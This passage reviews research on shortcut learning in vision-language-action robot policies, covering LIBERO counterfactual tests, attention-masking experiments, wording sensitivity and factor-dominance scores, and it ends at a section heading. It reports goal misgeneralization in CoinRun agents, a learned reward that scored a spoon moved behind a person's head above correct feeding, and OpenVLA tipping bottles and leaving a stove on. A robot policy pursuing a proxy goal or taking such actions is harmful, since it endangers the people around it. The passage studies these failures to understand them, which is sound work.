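Initialization may also matter, since a VLA's action expert usually starts with random weights. Xu and colleagues argue that the action expert, which learns only from the robot data, comes to rely on visual cues, and that the gradients passed back from it during training degrade the language model's abilities.

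*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) provides some evidence about where in a policy a correlation turns into a preference. Its experiments block selected connections between parts of a vision-language-action model's input. In the early layers, visual cues that had gone with a task in training pushed the model's internal representation of the action toward the shortcut. Later layers brought the representation back into line with the instruction in some models but not in others, so two policies can learn the same correlation and behave differently.

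The easier cue is sometimes in the instruction. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a failure in which the word "red" triggers a learned downward motion, wherever the red object is. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) likewise describes policies that use the instruction to recall a familiar trajectory or location and use vision only to adjust it. The instruction is a task-relevant factor, so such a policy uses one part of $u$ but neglects another, the object's current position.

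### Tying the viewpoint to the object's position

Xing and colleagues tested their account on the bowl-and-plate tasks of LIBERO-Spatial. They removed the second bowl from the original scenes, leaving only one target. The bowl's starting position and the matching instruction were relevant to the task, while the camera angle was irrelevant. Each half of the training data paired its own range of camera angles with its own set of bowl positions. Each task had 200 demonstrations, made by rendering each of 50 recorded trajectories from four random angles.

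For the test, they swapped the pairs, showing the policy positions from one half at angles from the other, and recorded how often it succeeded. People also scored videos of the attempts: 1 point for a clear shortcut, 0.5 for ambiguous behavior, such as reaching midway between two places, and 0 for an attempt to follow the instruction, whether or not it succeeded. The average score distinguishes a policy that goes to the wrong place from one that is just clumsy at an unfamiliar angle.

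They tested three models. They trained two from scratch, Diffusion Policy, which takes only images and no instruction, and MiniVLA, a small VLA. They fine-tuned the third, π0, from its pretrained weights to see whether extensive training on robot data would protect it.

All three policies relied completely on the angle when the two halves covered narrow, widely separated ranges of angles, and none succeeded on the swapped pairs. Pretraining therefore didn't prevent π0 from relying on a correlation in the fine-tuning data. Widening the ranges or moving them closer together first reduced the reliance and later led to some successes. For the two VLAs, adding bowl positions to each half or interleaving the positions of the two halves also helped.

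Extra positions did not help Diffusion Policy. Xing and colleagues suggest that, without an instruction, the policy couldn't separate relevant visual features from irrelevant ones. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the formula doesn't predict it, since more positions raise $C$ whether or not the policy takes language input.

MiniVLA's success on the swapped pairs dropped to zero when Xing and colleagues increased the number of training viewpoints from the two used in the comparison to ten, but gave each of the ten tasks its own viewpoint. The formal account explains why. With two viewpoints, if the ten positions are equally common and each viewpoint covers five of them, knowing the viewpoint provides one of the 3.3 bits needed to identify the position, and the normalized score is 0.46. With one viewpoint per task, the viewpoint identifies the position completely and the score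 is 1. The score would have been 0 if demonstrators had recorded every task from all ten viewpoints. A factor needs to vary independently of the task, and counting viewpoints doesn't show whether it does.

Xing and colleagues changed the data and held the model fixed, so the experiment establishes cause and effect. It is weaker evidence of how common such shortcuts are. They chose ranges of angles near the point where each model's behavior changed, and they used different settings for different models, so the results can't be used to rank the three models by robustness. They also showed the basic failure on a real arm, where π0 followed the camera angle instead of the instruction.

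### Shortcuts in image classifiers

Robot policies share this weakness with other learned systems. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data resembling the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. In the paper's simplest example, a network learns to tell stars from moons. The stars in its training images are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. Rules based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or location would each fit these images. The network learned the location rule and did no better than chance once location no longer predicted the class.

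Geirhos and colleagues add that a convolutional network, which processes every part of an image in the same way, could not use this shortcut. A network's design therefore affects which regularities it can use.

Their medical example is closer to the robot case. A classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray images performed surprisingly poorly on images from new hospitals. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and based its predictions partly on how common pneumonia was there. A policy does something similar when it identifies a laboratory from its camera angle and then performs that laboratory's usual task.

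In both settings, training rewards anything that predicts the recorded answer, and held-out examples contain the same correlations. Geirhos and colleagues also report that large and varied datasets still allow many shortcuts, which fits the robot data. The main difference is that a policy moves the arm, whose new position becomes part of the policy's next input, while a classifier's answer doesn't affect the next image it receives.

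### Causal confusion in imitation and reward learning

This feedback creates a type of correlation that image classifiers don't face. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts the driver's behavior very well but is useless on the road, because the light is an effect of braking. A network trained on images without the dashboard has to base its braking on pedestrians instead, and it drives better.

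Giving a policy more information can make it behave worse. De Haan and colleagues displayed the previous action as a symbol on the screen in the video game Pong. A policy trained with this symbol predicted held-out demonstrations more accurately than one trained without it, but scored lower when it played. They also cite results from a driving simulator, where a policy that received the car's recent path predicted the demonstrations better but drove only about half as far. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls a policy's reliance on its own previous action the copycat problem.

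A grasping policy that receives earlier images or joint positions could develop a similar fault. In successful demonstrations, a gripper that has started to close nearly always keeps closing, so the policy could learn to continue the motion whether or not anything is between the fingers.

In training, the brake light and the camera angle both predict the action, though neither is relevant to the task. The brake light stops being informative as soon as the policy takes over the driving, even on the same road, so an ordinary test drive exposes the fault. The link between a camera angle and a task lasts until the camera moves, so a policy that depends on it can pass every test in the laboratory where it was trained.

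De Haan and colleagues also show why more passive observation may not reveal which factors influence the expert. Each of $n$ possible factors either influences the expert or doesn't, so there are $2^n$ candidate explanations, and several may fit the same demonstrations. Their method distinguishes between these explanations by intervening, either by asking the expert what to do in selected situations or by running candidate policies and observing the results.

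Some robots learn a reward function, a formula that scores behavior, before they learn how to act. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward functions on 52,326 comparisons in which one of two simulated attempts at a task was marked as better. They then trained policies by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy by trial and error to increase its reward. In one task, a robot feeds a person with a spoon. Nearly all the recorded attempts approached from the front, so the reward function learned to favor a smaller signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller distance. A signed difference can keep falling after the spoon has passed the mouth, so the reward function gave the robot a higher score for moving the spoon behind the person's head.

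The learned reward function was correct on 97.6% of the held-out comparisons, but the policy trained on it fed the person successfully in only 60% of attempts, compared with 99% for a policy trained on the true reward. On an itch-scratching task, the learned reward function was correct on 92.8% of comparisons, and the policy trained on it succeeded in 1% of attempts, compared with 97% for a policy trained on the true reward.

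Here the robot misread a relevant factor, the position of the spoon, rather than an irrelevant one like the background. An imitation policy's shortcut shows up when circumstances happen to break the correlation, but reinforcement learning searches for high-scoring behavior, which drives the robot toward situations where the learned reward is wrong. Tien and colleagues' learned reward scored the faulty feeding policy more than twice as high as the good one.

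### Goal misgeneralization

A system can also learn the wrong goal when its reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents generally ran past it to the end, still avoiding the obstacles skillfully. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its capabilities in a new situation but appears to pursue a different goal from the one it was trained on. They contrast it with a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

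"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" gives two requirements for an agent to learn the wrong goal. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the true objective during training but not afterward. Varied levels taught the agents to avoid obstacles, but could not teach them that the coin mattered, because the coin's position never varied. The ten viewpoints in the LIBERO experiment failed for a similar reason.

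A few exceptions may be enough to break the link. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. Small variations helped much less in a maze where the agent had to find cheese. When the cheese was placed at random within a region in the upper right, the agent kept relying on location unless the region was quite large. For robot data, this suggests that a few demonstrations with the mug on the other side of the table may weaken the link more than many with the mug slightly displaced. But these agents learned by trial and error, and a policy that imitates a fixed set of recordings may need more exceptions.

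The arm that picks up the coke can when someone asks for the spoon resembles the agent that runs past the coin, since both still act skillfully but on the wrong target. However, Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization doesn't apply directly, because the arm's policy learned to predict recorded movements rather than to maximize a reward. The definition also requires that the pursuit of some goal explain the behavior better than a fixed routine would, and a grasp of the can in its usual place fits both explanations. Moving the can would help to distinguish them. If the arm follows the can, it has learned to seek the wrong object, but if it closes on the empty spot, it has learned to repeat a motion.

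## Reaching for the familiar object or the familiar place

A robot arm that picks up the wrong object may be targeting that object or repeating a motion from training. Researchers tell the two apart with counterfactual tests, which change one factor, such as the instruction or an object's position, and keep the rest of the scene fixed. Most of these tests use the LIBERO benchmark because its small set of tasks makes it easy to check what a policy was trained to do in each scene.

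### New requests in familiar scenes

Without instructions, the policies that Fang and colleagues tested succeeded mainly when each scene was paired with a single task. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 98.2% of the time on LIBERO-Object but 10.0% on LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share one scene. π0.5 succeeded 56.6% and 10.2% of the time, respectively. But a policy without an instruction can rely only on the image, so this test doesn't show what the policies do when given an instruction for a different task.

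Fang and colleagues built a benchmark, LIBERO-CF, to create that conflict. It keeps LIBERO's scene layouts but assigns 50 new tasks that are feasible in them. Some involve objects that had only stood in the background, while others require a different target, a longer sequence of steps or an object absent from fine-tuning. Each policy attempted each task 50 times. The researchers recorded how often the gripper touched the named object, how often the policy completed the requested task, and how often it carried out the scene's original task instead.

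OpenVLA-OFT touched the named object in 4.7% of attempts and completed the requested task in 0.4%, but completed the original task in 78.6%. π0.5 touched the named object in 30.8% of attempts, completed the requested task in 13.2% and completed the original task in 60.9%. π0 and X-VLA, a smaller model, completed the original task less often (45.0% and 39.3%) but still rarely completed the requested one (9.6% and 13.8%).

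The policies often completed the original task when given a new one, which is stronger evidence of a shortcut than low success on the new tasks. A policy may fail a new task because it lacks the skill to lift an unfamiliar object, but that would not explain why it competently performs a different task.

Maps of where π0.5 grasped, each from 50 trials, show the same bias toward the training target. With the training instruction, the grasps clustered tightly around that target. With a new instruction, they spread over both the requested object and the training target. With no instruction, most were at the training target.

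Fang and colleagues then removed the training target from 15 of these scenes and repeated the same requests. On average across OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5, contact with the requested object rose from 39.0% to 64.4% of attempts, and success rose from 20.0% to 40.0%. The policies therefore seem to be drawn to the usual target when it is in view. Part of the gain may come from having one fewer wrong object to choose, and removing a different object instead would show how much. Even with the usual target gone, OpenVLA-OFT touched the requested object in only 31.9% of attempts, up from 6.8%.

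### Grasping at empty air

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) instructed a robot arm to pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket, but removed the bottle. The arm still moved to the bottle's usual position and closed its gripper on nothing. When they put alphabet soup in the bottle's place, the arm picked up the soup. When they left the bottle where it was and replaced the instruction with "xxx" or a random string of letters, the arm made nearly the same movement as before.

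The arm was repeating a movement, and it did so when given meaningless instructions, which suggests that the scene was enough to trigger it. Zhou and colleagues present these cases as illustrations and give no trial counts, so the cases show that the behavior occurs but not how often.

When they moved the object, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero beyond about 0.2 units in the simulator, while π0.5 still had some success up to about 0.4. On LIBERO-Goal with changed positions, π0.5 succeeded in 38% of attempts and the other two in none. These success rates don't show where the arm went, so a policy that failed may have gone to the old position, or it may have reached the object and fumbled the grasp.

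### Scene shortcut and instruction shortcut

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* records where the gripper first closes, which separates where a policy reaches from how well it grasps. It tests six VLAs: OpenVLA-OFT, π0, π0.5, π0-FAST (a version of π0 that outputs actions as a sequence of tokens), SmolVLA and TurboVLA.

In one test, the requested object swapped places with another object while the instruction stayed the same. Five of the policies closed the gripper at the requested object's old position in 796 of 800 episodes and never on the object. π0.5 went to the old position in 121 of 200 episodes and to the moved object in 42.

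This test cannot show whether the scene or the instruction sends the arm to the old place, because both always accompanied that movement in training. A further test separates the two by keeping the scene the same and giving the instruction used in training for another object in it.

Suppose the scene comes from the soup task but the request is for milk. In this scene's demonstrations, the arm always went to the soup's position. The milk's own demonstrations used another arrangement, in which the milk was neither at the soup's position nor where it is now. An arm that goes to the soup's position is taking the scene shortcut, repeating the movement paired with the scene in training regardless of the instruction. An arm that goes to the milk's old position is taking the instruction shortcut, going where the named object used to be. The arm goes to the milk only if the policy locates it in the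 current image. The table gives the number of episodes in which the gripper first closed at each place.

| Policy | Episodes | Place of the scene's usual task | Requested object's training place | Requested object | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
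| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA mostly took the scene shortcut, and the three π models mostly took the instruction shortcut. The requested object was the first thing the gripper closed on in two of 1,000 episodes. The three places differ in all five test scenes, but in many ordinary scenes a shortcut happens to lead to the right object, so this is not the error rate to expect from a typical request.

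A separate experiment confirms the result for OpenVLA-OFT. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) tested policies by giving them another task's instruction in an unchanged scene. On the six LIBERO-Object tasks where the newly requested object was present, OpenVLA-OFT carried out the scene's usual task in 96.0% of attempts. It never did so on LIBERO-Goal, where it had needed the instructions during training to tell ten tasks apart. OpenVLA-OFT can therefore use language, but it relies on the scene when each scene went with only one task in training.

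In the same test on LIBERO-Object, the original OpenVLA carried out the scene's task in only 2.0% of attempts, though this doesn't mean that it followed the new request. The result shows that the data alone don't determine which shortcut a policy takes. The changes that turned OpenVLA into OpenVLA-OFT probably matter too.

*OGAM* (2026) reports a test of OpenVLA on 87 instructions that recombined familiar verbs, objects and relations. A language model had classified 24 of them as feasible, and OpenVLA completed none of these. In 43 of the 87 episodes, it performed or visibly attempted a task from training. Instructions that named the plate led it to move toward the bowl, as in the training task "put the bowl on the plate". Most of the instructions were infeasible, so for many of them no movement would have been right. But moving toward the bowl in response to the word "plate" is what the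 instruction shortcut would produce.

In 13 episodes, OpenVLA replaced the requested action with a dangerous one, such as tipping over a wine bottle. When told to "put the rack in the stove", it turned the stove on and left it unattended.

### Two routes from the instruction to the arm

π0.5 sometimes reached a moved object where the other five policies never did, so it must have some ability to find the named object in the image. A masking experiment in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* tests whether that ability influences the arm and what works against it.

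The tokens in a VLA exchange information through attention, in which each token draws on others with weights that depend on their content. In π0.5, the instruction can reach the action tokens, which produce the movement, by two routes. On the grounding pathway, the image tokens attend to the instruction, and the action tokens then attend to the image tokens. If the instruction names butter, for example, this route can convey which part of the image shows it. On the direct pathway, the action tokens attend to the instruction without going through the image tokens.

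The researchers blocked one pathway at a time by setting the attention weights along it to zero in every layer, while keeping the camera images and the instruction the same. If the policy did not use the grounding pathway, blocking it would not change how often the arm reached for the moved object. If the direct pathway pulled the arm toward the object's old place, blocking it would make the arm reach for the moved object more often.

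Each condition was tested for 200 episodes on five tasks in which the requested object had swapped places with another. In two of these tasks, the object's new position was one that other tasks had used in training, so the arm could have reached it by repeating a learned movement. The count of reaches to the moved object therefore excludes those two tasks, but the count of successes includes all five.

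| Blocked route | Reaches to the moved object | Closes at its training place | Successful episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Grounding pathway | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct pathway | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

Blocking the grounding pathway eliminated all 29 reaches, so π0.5 had been using the image to find the object in those episodes. Blocking the direct pathway more than doubled the reaches and roughly halved the closes at the old place. The same instruction therefore guided the arm toward the object through the grounding pathway and away from it through the direct pathway. Blocking both left only 4 reaches, which shows that the reaches gained by blocking the direct pathway depended on the grounding pathway. A repeat with 250 episodes per condition gave the same pattern, with 35 reaches when nothing was blocked, 0 without the grounding pathway and 71 without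 the direct one.

Blocking a pathway puts the network in a state it never encountered in training, but this alone is unlikely to explain the odd behavior. With the direct pathway blocked in the original scenes, the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes. This also explains why ordinary tests don't reveal the problem. When the object is in its training place, both pathways lead to the same spot, so a policy can still reach it with either one blocked.

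To find out what the direct pathway carries, the researchers had the action tokens read a different instruction than the image tokens did. In the task with the moved orange juice, the image tokens always read the correct instruction. When the action tokens read an instruction for a second object, 16 of the gripper's 50 first closes were at the place that object had occupied in training. None were when the action tokens read the correct instruction or no instruction. The direct pathway can therefore carry a remembered location along with the words. This is a problem for some of the corrections that build on these diagnoses, because increasing the instruction's overall influence would amplify this memory along with the grounding.

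The same error can have a different cause in another policy. Blocking the direct pathway in π0 changed almost nothing, with 198 of 200 first gripper closes at the object's old place, compared with 197 before. One likely reason is that π0 has little grounding for the direct pathway to override. In π0.5, attention from the words that name the object to the part of the image that shows it was 6.4 times the image average after the object had moved, while in π0 it was 0.8 times. High attention doesn't prove that a policy uses what it attends to, but for π0.5 the masking experiment provides the causal evidence.

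Success also fell the farther the target had moved. In LIBERO-Goal scenes where the researchers moved the target and left its old place empty, π0.5 reached every target moved less than 20 cm, 55% of those moved 20 to 30 cm and 24% of those moved farther. π0 reached 42.5% of targets moved less than 20 cm and none of those moved farther. The action tokens attend less to an object the farther it is from the gripper, so the policies may use vision to correct a movement near its end but not to redirect it from the start. This fits LIBERO-PRO, where success also collapsed with distance and π0.5 kept succeeding at greater distances than the other policies.

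### Why π0.5 seems to follow both habits

Fang and colleagues' results suggest that π0.5 falls back on the scene's usual task. In the test with the milk and soup arrangement, however, it went to where the requested object had been during training in 157 of 200 episodes, and to the scene's usual place in only 36. Both groups tested the same kind of policy, and *Seeing Is Not Reaching* reports nearly the same success rates for π0.5 on parts of LIBERO-CF as Fang and colleagues do, so the difference more likely comes from the requests.

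Every request in the milk-and-soup test repeats the training instruction for another object, so the words can lead the policy to a place it learned in training. Many requests in LIBERO-CF don't repeat a training instruction in this way. Ten of its 15 tasks based on LIBERO-Spatial ask for the cookie box or the ramekin, and no task in the Spatial, Object or Goal suites has either as the object to pick up. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) lists the ten tasks in the Long suite, and none of them does either. These four suites supplied all of π0.5's LIBERO fine-tuning data. An instruction that names the ramekin therefore can't lead the policy to a place learned for that object, which leaves the habit tied to the scene.

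Whether an object had its own training task doesn't predict how often π0.5 finds it. In the rerun of LIBERO-CF, π0.5 reached the ramekin in at most 2% of attempts in any layout, but it reached the cookie box in between 4% and 100% of attempts, depending on the layout. For the five requests that name a black bowl in a position familiar from training, the range was 4% to 96%. If the explanation is right, a training task should affect where the arm goes when it errs, but testing that would require breaking down the misdirected grasps by request.

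The LIBERO-CF tasks based on LIBERO-Object look like a counterexample, but in them the two shortcuts may lead to the same object. π0.5 was told to pick up something other than the scene's usual target and still touched that target in 68.8% of attempts, even though most of the other groceries in the scenes probably have training tasks of their own. However, every LIBERO-Object task places its target at one of the same two positions. Suppose the milk and the soup share a training position, and the robot is told to pick up the milk in the soup's scene. An arm that returns to the milk's old position will close on the soup, and LIBERO-CF will count that as the scene's usual task. The test in the table above avoided this ambiguity by leaving out such scenes.

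The masking experiment also indicates that π0.5 uses both shortcuts. With both pathways blocked, no information from the instruction could reach the action tokens, yet the gripper still closed at the training place in 86 of 200 episodes, so the scene alone was enough to send it there. The instruction shortcut seems to prevail when the model learned a destination for the words during training, and the scene shortcut appears when it learned none or the words are missing.

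### From "stove" to "hot plate"

If a policy follows an instruction by retrieving a practiced movement, slightly rewording the instruction could make the retrieval fail even though the meaning and the scene stay the same. In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) report that π0.5 turned on the stove in a LIBERO task in 100% of attempts when told to "switch on the stove" but in 2% when told to "switch on the hot plate". Replacing "plate" with "dish" in another instruction lowered its success rate by 56 percentage points.

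The pattern across tasks fits retrieval well, because poor wording did the most damage where training had attached a movement to the usual words. Watts and Cui compared 426 pairs of instructions that differed by a single edit. On tasks included in π0.5's fine-tuning, 44% of the pairs differed significantly in success, by at least 18 points. On LIBERO tasks outside the fine-tuning set, 5% did, about what chance would produce at their significance threshold. Convoluted wording reduced success from 97% to 47% on the fine-tuned tasks but made no measurable difference on the others, where π0.5 succeeded about half the time whether the wording was standard, natural or convoluted. Wording still had some effect on those tasks, since a search for the best wording raised success to 66%.

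The 44% figure overstates how fragile a typical instruction is, because a language model chose the pairs from earlier results as likely to show a difference. But both groups of tasks were selected this way, so the selection doesn't easily explain the gap between them.

π0.5 can't be matching whole sentences. The training instruction in LIBERO-Goal is "turn on the stove", and "switch on the stove" worked perfectly. "Stove" seems to be the word that counts. Nor does a word have to occur in the training data to work: for a version of π0 trained on the Bridge dataset, "pepsi" did 39 points better than "soda", although the training data contained no Pepsi. Writing "Pepsi" with a capital letter cost 44 points. Such a policy responds to something closer to the form of the words than to their meaning, but it does generalize to some new ones.

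One result seems to contradict retrieval. In one comparison, π0.5 succeeded in 100% of attempts with "fire up the stove" but in only 6% with "turn on the stove", the exact wording from training. This may be because the comparison took place in a different kitchen. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* reports 100% success for π0.5 with "turn on the stove" in the LIBERO-Goal scene, where the policy learned that instruction. In another scene, the policy might respond to the familiar instruction by moving the arm to where the stove stood in LIBERO-Goal, but use the image when the wording is new. The instruction shortcut would then be the cause of the failure.

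This explanation is untested, and so is the simplest reading of the "hot plate" result. Watts and Cui measured whether the arm succeeded, not where it went. Given the instruction "switch on the hot plate", the policy may have retrieved no movement, or it may have retrieved the wrong one because "plate" also names another common object in LIBERO. A record of where the gripper went would distinguish the two.

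The sensitivity to "hot plate" also seems at odds with Zhou and colleagues' finding that a meaningless string changed nothing. Their example came from a scene with one practiced task, where the image was enough. Wording should matter more in a scene with several tasks, because the policy can't determine from the image alone which one to do. LIBERO-Goal is the extreme case, with ten tasks in one scene, and policies fail there without an instruction.

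For the Bridge version of π0, Watts and Cui also searched for the wording that worked best on each task. With the standard instructions, the success rate was 21 points higher on tasks whose nouns all occurred in the training language than on tasks with unfamiliar nouns. The best wording shrank this gap to 3 points. Much of the apparent inability to handle new objects was therefore a failure to connect the request to a skill the policy already had.

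### Evidence from real robots

Most of these results come from policies fine-tuned on a few dozen simulated tasks, each with its own nearly fixed layout. Such training encourages memorization, so a robot trained on more varied data might depend less on familiar scenes and places.

Fang and colleagues repeated their test with a real Franka arm. They started from a version of π0.5 already trained on DROID, the large real-robot dataset, and fine-tuned it on scenes with three possible tasks each. One task had 20 demonstrations and the other two had one each, except in a scene with unfamiliar objects, where the other two had none. They varied the objects' positions and ran ten trials per instruction.

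In five of these scenes, the robot was asked only to pick up an object that had one demonstration or none, for a total of 100 attempts. Across these tasks, the arm went for the named object in 64 attempts, the object with 20 demonstrations in 23, and another wrong object in 13. In simulation, π0.5 touched the usual target in 65.6% of attempts. The physical robot was therefore also drawn to the practiced object, but much less strongly.

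The habit was also much stronger when only a word for a position distinguished the target than when the objects had familiar names and looked different. In a scene with three identical cups, the demonstrations mostly showed the middle one. When the instruction asked for the left or right cup, the arm took the middle one in 15 of 20 attempts, which accounted for 15 of the 23 errors. In a scene with cans of Coke, Sprite and Fanta, which differ in color and label, the arm made one such error in 20 attempts.

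Some of the wrong choices looked like confusion between two little-practiced targets rather than habit. When the instruction asked for the corn can in the bowl, the arm went for the can on the plate in five of ten trials and never for the can on the table, which had 20 demonstrations. Counting every wrong object as evidence of dataset bias would miss this distinction.

In longer tasks, the policy tended to repeat the sequence it had been shown. It learned from 20 demonstrations of putting an apple and then a banana on a tray. When asked to place only the apple, it added the banana in eight of ten trials. When asked for the banana first, it kept the demonstrated order in four of ten.

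The comparison between simulation and reality is uneven because the physical scenes had only three possible tasks, and the policy can learn from even a single demonstration of an alternative that the scene doesn't determine the task. When Fang and colleagues left that demonstration out, the arm never picked up the left or right cup in 20 trials, compared with 4 successes in 20 when they included it. With ten trials per instruction, differences between individual scenes are also uncertain.

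Simulation could also hide some problems. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) points out that LIBERO's instructions are short and follow fixed patterns, and its layouts let a policy rely on the image when the words are unclear. Its tests may therefore understate how much wording matters in a less orderly setting. Results for the Bridge version of π0 support this concern. It learned from real demonstrations, with reworded instructions added to make it less sensitive to phrasing. A single edit to an instruction could still change its success rate by up to 61 points, although Watts and Cui measured this in a simulator.

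The real-robot results show that the effect is not just an artifact of simulation, but they come from policies fine-tuned narrowly, on 20 demonstrations of one task in each scene. Broader training doesn't necessarily remove the effect, since the policies that picked up the coke can in Xing and colleagues' simulated spoon task had been trained on a large pool of real demonstrations.

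## Choosing by colour, shape, position or size

An instruction such as "pick up the small blue cup on the left" describes its target in several ways. In most scenes one or two of these clues are enough, so a policy that responds only to colour will often pick the right object. Policies also follow some clues more reliably than others. Fang and colleagues' physical robot rarely confused cans of different colours, but it usually took the wrong cup when the instruction distinguished three identical cups only by a position word. To find out which clue a policy relies on, researchers have to test it in scenes where the clues point to different objects.

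### Asking for a blue cup that isn't there

In *Scale Up Strategically*, Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026) built such a test with a simulated Panda arm. They divided each instruction into five factors: the verb and the object's size, colour, type (such as cup, star or car) and position on the table. To compare two factors, they fine-tuned a pretrained policy on demonstrations in which the two are perfectly correlated.

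Suppose every star in the demonstrations is blue and every cup is red. The policy can then follow "grasp the blue star" by finding something blue or by finding a star, and both methods work equally well during training. After training, Qi and colleagues ask for a blue cup in a scene that contains only a blue star and a red cup. The policy has followed colour if the arm reaches for the star, and object type if it reaches for the cup. The layout varied at random during training, so the arm can't be returning to a place associated with the word "blue".

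Both factors here are relevant to the task, unlike a camera angle or a tablecloth. The shortcut is to use only half of the description.

The Factor Dominance Rate (FDR) summarises the outcome. If $N_1$ rollouts follow the first factor and $N_2$ follow the second, then

$$\text{FDR}=\frac{N_1-N_2}{N_1+N_2}$$

The score is 100% if every counted rollout follows the first factor, −100% if every one follows the second, and 0 if they split evenly. Suppose that in 400 rollouts the arm goes for the blue star 220 times, the red cup 60 times and neither 120 times. The score is (220 − 60)/280, or 57%. The arm followed colour in 79% of the counted rollouts and 55% of all rollouts. The score would be the same if the arm had gone for the star 22 times, the cup 6 times and neither 372 times, so it doesn't measure how often the policy acted on either factor.

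Qi and colleagues ran this test on all ten pairs of factors, with 300 demonstrations for each pair. They tested six models: π0, π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT, GR00T-N1.7, X-VLA and Genie-Envisioner, which builds on a video model. Each model did 400 rollouts per pair, or 4,000 in total. Gemini-2.5-Flash, a general-purpose vision-language model, judged from video which factor the arm had followed in each rollout.

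### From ten scores to one ranking

Qi and colleagues rank the factors by giving each one a point for every other factor it beats by more than 5%. Colour comes first for five of the six models and ties with object type for X-VLA. Their overall order is colour, object type, position, verb, then size, with ties allowed between adjacent factors. They acknowledge OpenVLA-OFT as an exception because position comes last for that model.

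The table shows the scores behind this order, in per cent, with the higher-ranked factor listed first. A negative score means the lower-ranked factor had the stronger effect.

| Pair | π0.5 | Average of six models | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour over object type | 57.3 | 32.2 | 17.5 to 57.3 |
| Colour over position | 38.6 | 29.1 | 8.4 to 39.5 |
| Colour over verb | 4.0 | 7.7 | 1.0 to 22.0 |
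| Colour over size | 54.0 | 46.6 | 30.9 to 56.0 |
| Object type over position | −3.8 | 8.3 | −3.8 to 20.9 |
| Object type over verb | 9.2 | 13.2 | −16.0 to 25.3 |
| Object type over size | 22.0 | 24.6 | 1.6 to 52.4 |
| Position over verb | 7.4 | 6.1 | −4.5 to 14.2 |
| Position over size | 7.9 | 11.3 | −19.8 to 32.0 |
| Verb over size | 26.3 | 28.0 | 4.5 to 41.3 |

Colour beats object type, position and size in all 18 comparisons, mostly by a wide margin. This is the firmest result in the study. Colour's lead over the verb is much smaller, with a score below 7% for five of the six models. The ranking places colour first and the verb fourth, but it doesn't show how small this lead is, because a win by 6% earns the same point as a win by 57%.

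A score that small could easily be chance. Even if all 400 rollouts count, an evenly balanced policy will score between about −10% and 10% in 19 out of 20 repetitions of the test. The 5% threshold is therefore too low to separate a real preference from noise in a single model. Colour comes out ahead of the verb in all six models, which would be unlikely if there were no difference, so a slight advantage is plausible. Repeating the fine-tuning might also shift the scores, and the 10% margin doesn't allow for that.

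Qi and colleagues repeated the ranking with a threshold of 10% and concluded that the order holds. The factors at the top and bottom mostly keep their places, but those in the middle change. For π0.5, position falls from a tie for second place to a tie for last, below the verb. For GR00T-N1.7, colour, object type and position all tie for first. The order of the weaker factors matters in practice because Qi and colleagues use the ranking to decide which demonstrations to collect.

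### Why the verb doesn't fit the scale

Colour leads object type by 32% on average and the verb by only 8%, even though object type beats the verb. The scores therefore don't measure strength on a single scale, probably because the verb tests involve a different choice.

In these tests, one of the two objects does fit the request. Suppose the policy learned to grasp spheres and pull cars, and is now told to "grasp the car" with a car and a sphere on the table. If the arm grasps the sphere, it has followed the verb but chosen the wrong object. Pulling the car is the wrong action on the right object. The arm can also succeed by grasping the car, whereas it could not succeed when asked for the blue cup.

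Qi and colleagues list success as a separate label, but their prompt for the verb tests asks the judge only whether the action was the instructed one, the competing one or neither, and doesn't ask which object the arm acted on. A correct grasp of the car and a mistaken grasp of the sphere would both count as the instructed action. The correct runs would therefore inflate the verb's score unless another check removes them. Some of the verbs are also hard to tell apart on video, because "grasp" and "lift" begin with the same movement, and "push" and "slide" can look much alike.

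The judge also introduces errors. Qi and colleagues compared its labels with human labels on 80 rollouts, all from π0.5, and found 88.7% agreement. Agreement was 83% when the arm had followed the first factor of the pair and 93% when it had followed the second. If a policy followed each factor in 100 rollouts and the judge assigned every misjudged rollout to the other factor, it would count 83 + 7 = 90 rollouts for the first factor and 17 + 93 = 110 for the second. The policy would score −10% despite having no preference.

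The gap between 83% and 93% may be due to chance, because so few rollouts were labelled. If it is real and holds in all the tests, it puts the first factor in each pair at a disadvantage. The verb comes first in the verb tests, so the judge's errors could account for colour's whole lead there in most models. In the other colour tests, colour comes first, and the same errors would make its lead look smaller than it is.

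### A correlation that the experimenters planted

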